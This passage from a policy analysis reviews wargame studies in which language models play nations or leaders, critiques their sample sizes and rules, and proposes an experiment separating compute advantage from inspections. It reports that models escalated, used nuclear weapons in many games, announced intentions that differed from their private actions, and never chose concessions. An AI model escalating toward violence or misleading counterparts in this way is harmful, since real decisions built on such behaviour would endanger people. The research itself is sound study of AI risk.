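Language models can play far more games than people can, but they are doubtful substitutes for human players. Lamparth and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a scenario that human teams had also played, and ran 80 games for each configuration. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models did not match people better. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the simulated teams chose. This is a serious weakness for studying international security, where a great deal may depend on who is in charge.

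In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight simulated nations interact for 14 turns. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios (neutral, invasion and cyberattack), for 150 games in total, and scored every action by its severity.

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
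| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated during the games. Military capacity grew in every scenario, although the models could have disarmed. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons, but GPT-4 never did. These models date from 2023 and have long been superseded, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its findings. Rivera and colleagues called it a proof of concept.

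Payne had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers. One state had 1,944 warheads and the other had 347 but a larger army. In each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them through simulated accidents that randomly escalated a model's choice. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions.

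In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force but lost all four games against other models, because its opponents learned that it would not use that force. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight games. Payne concludes that superior capability brings no strategic benefit to a state that isn't willing to use it, which bears directly on the compute view.

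This result is suggestive, but it comes from 21 games, which Payne acknowledges are too few for robust statistics. If deadlines made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios. A more basic problem is that the rules penalised restraint, because the side with the more escalatory action gained territory each turn, and territory decided who won. The rules made relative security the goal and gave the players no inspections that might have made restraint safer.

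*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) comes closer to testing an institution. In simulated disputes over Greenland, language models escalated much less when the researchers framed the situation in terms of norms. But this framing only reminded players of norms, whereas an institution can also send inspectors to check whether a rival obeys them.

That study recorded 108,427 actions, which sounds like overwhelming evidence. Actions in the same game depend on one another, however, so they count for less than the same number of separate games. A standard correction is

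effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of observations, m is the number per game and ρ is how closely observations in the same game resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If ρ were 0.5, the 329 turns would be worth only about 40 independent ones.

### A design that separates compute from inspection

No published exercise or simulation appears to have varied compute and oversight separately. A fairly simple design could do so. In half of the games, state A would have nine times state B's compute, and in the other half the two states would have equal compute. Half of each group would play with inspections and half without. In games with inspections, each side would receive a report every turn on whether the other had broken an agreed limit on training, and the report would be right 90 percent of the time. A computer would assign games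 to the four conditions at random.

Rivera and colleagues' scale could measure escalation, but averaging the scores would be a mistake because thirty acts of de-escalation would cancel out a nuclear strike. A better measure of mutual security would be whether either side took a violent or nuclear action within 14 turns. Researchers could also measure relative security by recording which side got what it wanted.

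Suppose that violence breaks out in 60 percent of games without inspections, and that inspections reduce this to 40 percent. The number of games needed in each of the two groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of violence. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The answer is about 95 games with inspections and 95 without, or 190 in total. The same 190 games can also test the compute ratio, since half of them are at nine to one and half at parity.

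| Study | What differed between games | Games | Games in each compared group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Players' own choices | 43 | None assigned |
| RAND, to October 2025 | Crisis scenario | 52 | About 6 |
| Lamparth and colleagues, people | Weapon accuracy, crew training, China's attitude | 48 | About 24 |
| Lamparth and colleagues, models | The same | 80 per configuration | 40 |
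| Rivera and colleagues | Model and scenario | 150 | 10 |
| Payne | Models and scenario | 21 | 9 and 12 |
| Proposed design | Compute ratio and inspections | 190 | 95 |

Even the largest groups were less than half the size needed. With ten games per group, a test could reliably detect only a very large change, such as a fall from 80 percent to 20 percent.

The two camps probably most want to know whether inspections still work when one side is far ahead, and testing that would take many more games. Inspections might cut violence from 60 to 30 percent between equals, but only from 60 to 50 percent at nine to one. Detecting the difference between those two effects would take about 185 games in each of the four conditions, or 740 altogether. At RAND's average of 27 player hours per game, that is almost 20,000 player hours. Language models could play all 740 games, and teams of experts could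 repeat a few dozen to check whether people respond to the treatments the same way.

The hardest part of the design is deciding how compute affects the game. If nine times the compute lets A win nine cyberattacks out of ten, the designer has assumed the compute camp's conclusion. Inspectors who are never wrong would favour the governance camp just as much. The researchers should therefore repeat the test under several sets of rules, because a result that held under only one set would mostly reflect those rules. A's number of skilled AI agents might grow in proportion to its compute in one version and with the square root of its compute in another, and inspections might be 50, 70 or 90 percent reliable.

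Researchers could also use Payne's simulation to test an incident channel. In 86 percent of his games, an accident made some action more aggressive than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. Researchers could let half the players send their rivals evidence of accidents, then compare how often rivals retaliate with and without that evidence.

### Predictions that could prove each side wrong

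Both views also imply predictions about how real governments will behave, which a simulation can't show. These predictions are useful only if supporters state them in advance and say how long they will wait for them to come true.

| What to watch | Compute view | Governance view |
|---|---|---|
| The compute ratio shifts while an agreement is in force | The side that gains rewrites the limits or leaves | Both keep the limits while inspections work |
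| Serious AI incidents | They become rarer where a lead gives developers more time | They depend on the quality of oversight, whoever is ahead |
| A lead grows without any agreement | The rival backs down more often | The rival arms, sabotages or threatens more |
| Inspections stop but the ratio stays the same | Little changes | Each side assumes the worst, and crises become more common |

The most informative test would be whether a state obeys a burdensome limit during a large shift in compute. If the United States doubled its compute lead over China and still obeyed an inspected limit that it wanted to escape, this would count against the view that institutions merely reflect power. If it left the agreement even though inspectors had found no cheating, this would count against the view that good verification can hold a stronger state to an agreement. The Shenzhen promise on human involvement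 can't provide this test because it is easy to keep and nobody can check it.

Researchers could compare the number of serious incidents per million hours of AI agents' work at companies with similarly capable models but different oversight. If incident rates rose with capability and oversight made no difference, the case for shared oversight as a protection against accidents would be much weaker. If companies in the leading country had incident rates as high as their rivals' at the same level of capability, it would be hard to argue that the lead improved safety.

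Counts of reported incidents could be misleading, though, because careful companies detect a larger share of their own incidents. A company that detects 90 percent of its 10 incidents reports nine, while one that detects 30 percent of its 20 incidents reports six and looks safer. Counting only the incidents that victims or other outsiders discovered would reduce this problem.

A rival's response to a growing lead would be harder to judge, since much sabotage is secret. Still, if attacks on American data centres became rarer as the American lead grew, without a new agreement or much better defences, that would be some evidence against the governance view. A rise in attacks would cast doubt on the claim that a large lead deters them.

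In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how the speed of the AI race affects safety, a question that cuts across the two camps. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners. A period of rapid progress in which both governments could see what the other had built would help test these views. Fewer confrontations between states would support Kreps and more accidents would support Brundage, though both could happen at once.
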